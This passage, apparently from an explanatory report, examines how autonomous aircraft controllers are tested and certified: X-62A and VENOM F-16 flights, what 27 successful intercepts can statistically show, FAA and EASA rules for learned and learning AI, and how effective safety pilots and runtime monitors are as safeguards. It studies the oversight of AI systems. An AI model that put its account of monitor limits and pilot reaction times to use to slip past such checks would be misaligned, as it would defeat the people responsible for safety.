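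The school also tested stricter safety rules that month, meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its users set. These rules resemble the monitor described above. Kohler gives no results from the tests in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

The X-62A is one of a kind, but in July 2026 an agent flew a standard F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA (2026) says the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. According to Aerospace America, on the first flight the pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land.

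| Flights | Who could take over | How | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2023 | Safety pilots aboard | Independent means of disengaging the AI | Passes within 2,000 feet, with no disengagement during the dogfights |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Pilot aboard | Switch between human and AI control | The agent flew the jet between take-off and landing |

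The VENOM flight is a better test of whether AI can fly ordinary fighters, but so far it shows little about how well AI can fly them. DARPA plans to begin with dogfights and work up to four aircraft against four. Valpiani acknowledged that many hard questions remain about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war and how far people can trust it there.

### What 27 successes can prove

Lockheed Martin describes the intercepts as successful but does not say how many the agent attempted. Suppose it attempted 27 and none failed. If each attempt has a probability p of failing, the chance of 27 successes in a row is

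(1 − p)²⁷

This falls to 5% when p is about 10.5%. A failure rate any higher would make such a run of luck less than 5% likely, so 10.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n attempts without a failure, the upper limit is about

3/n = 3/27 ≈ 11%

The true failure rate could be far lower, but 27 successes cannot rule out a rate of one in ten. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

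The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. Twenty-seven intercepts of one type of jet from one test base provide little evidence of how the system would perform against an opponent who uses decoys or hides in cloud. If engineers change the agent between flights, the earlier successes are also weaker evidence of how the current version will perform.

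Testing alone can't practically show that the most serious failures in civil aviation are rare enough. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aircraft face strict requirements for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

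### Approving a component that nobody wrote

Because flight tests cannot provide enough evidence, civil regulators also examine how engineers designed a system. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement for the aircraft to the code that meets it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network. The agency expects its general safety regulations to be adequate for neural networks, but not its existing software guidance. It proposes more stress testing, new methods of assurance, and starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

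The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned component stops changing before it enters service. Its manufacturer can train new versions on data collected in flight, but has to show that each one is safe before installing it. A learning component keeps changing while people use it, so nobody can check every version in advance. The FAA treats learning components as a research topic and suggests they may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

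This rule would prevent the unexpected overnight changes that worry FSD drivers, at least in aircraft. It would also delay fixes, and the FAA accepts that having to check each version limits how often manufacturers can release one.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, sorts AI by how much people remain involved. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI can decide and act under human oversight, and level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications, which Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes as preparation for levels 1 and 2. They cover how manufacturers select training data, test a model and explain its limits to users. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first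 artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025).

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, the method used for the simulated X-62A controller. Comments closed on 12 August. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference still listed the 2025 specifications and the June guidance as proposals, and did not mention the second proposal. In the paper, EASA does not set a rule on learning in service, but it tells authorities to ask how a manufacturer will detect declining performance or changes in the data after approval.

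The United States is also still working out how to certify learned components. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report published in June 2026 on research that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to do this with confidence.

The ECA, which represents European pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it objecting to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track. Using a monitor would partly address this objection, because regulators could approve a simple program and backup that they do understand. But that works only where a measurable limit separates safe behaviour from unsafe.

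### Does the person in the seat count as a safeguard?

DARPA says that the VENOM switch ensures a safe environment for experiments. In this view, it is acceptable to fly software that nobody could certify if a trained pilot can disconnect it. EASA is more demanding. In its September paper, it says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong.

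The disagreement is partly about time. If the two jets in the 2023 dogfights were closing at 1,200 mph, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot who waited until then to see whether the agent would turn could hardly have prevented a collision. In the pull-out example, the aircraft needs 328 metres of height if a pilot takes two seconds to respond, compared with 178 metres if the automatic system responds in half a second.

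Test planners can give a safety pilot enough time and space to step in. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned formation flight with a neural network in control. The plan combines a monitor, a safety pilot, scenarios rehearsed in simulation, and enough space between the aircraft for the pilot to recover. In this test, the pilot is a credible safeguard because the other measures give the pilot time to act.

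A driver supervising FSD has few of these advantages. The driver has no test plan, may not know which situations are risky, and shares the road with people who have not agreed to take part. Test pilots also fly short missions during which they expect trouble, whereas a commuter may supervise the same route for months. The operator in the Tempe crash was paid to watch the road and still looked at a phone. Drivers supervising FSD do prevent crashes, but the Tempe crash is a strong reason not to assume that they will.

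How much safety a human supervisor adds depends on the share of failures they catch. If a controller makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours, a supervisor who catches nine in ten reduces accidents to one every 10,000 hours, while one who catches half reduces them to one every 2,000. The 2023 dogfights provide no estimate of this share for safety pilots, because none of the pilots had to disengage the AI. Testers could estimate it by introducing faults without warning, in a simulator or at a safe altitude, and counting how many the pilots catch in time.

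Even a slow supervisor may be useful for catching mistakes that a monitor cannot detect. For example, a pilot who sees that the aircraft ahead is an airliner can call off an intercept that breaks none of the monitor's limits, if the agent's approach leaves the pilot enough time to look.
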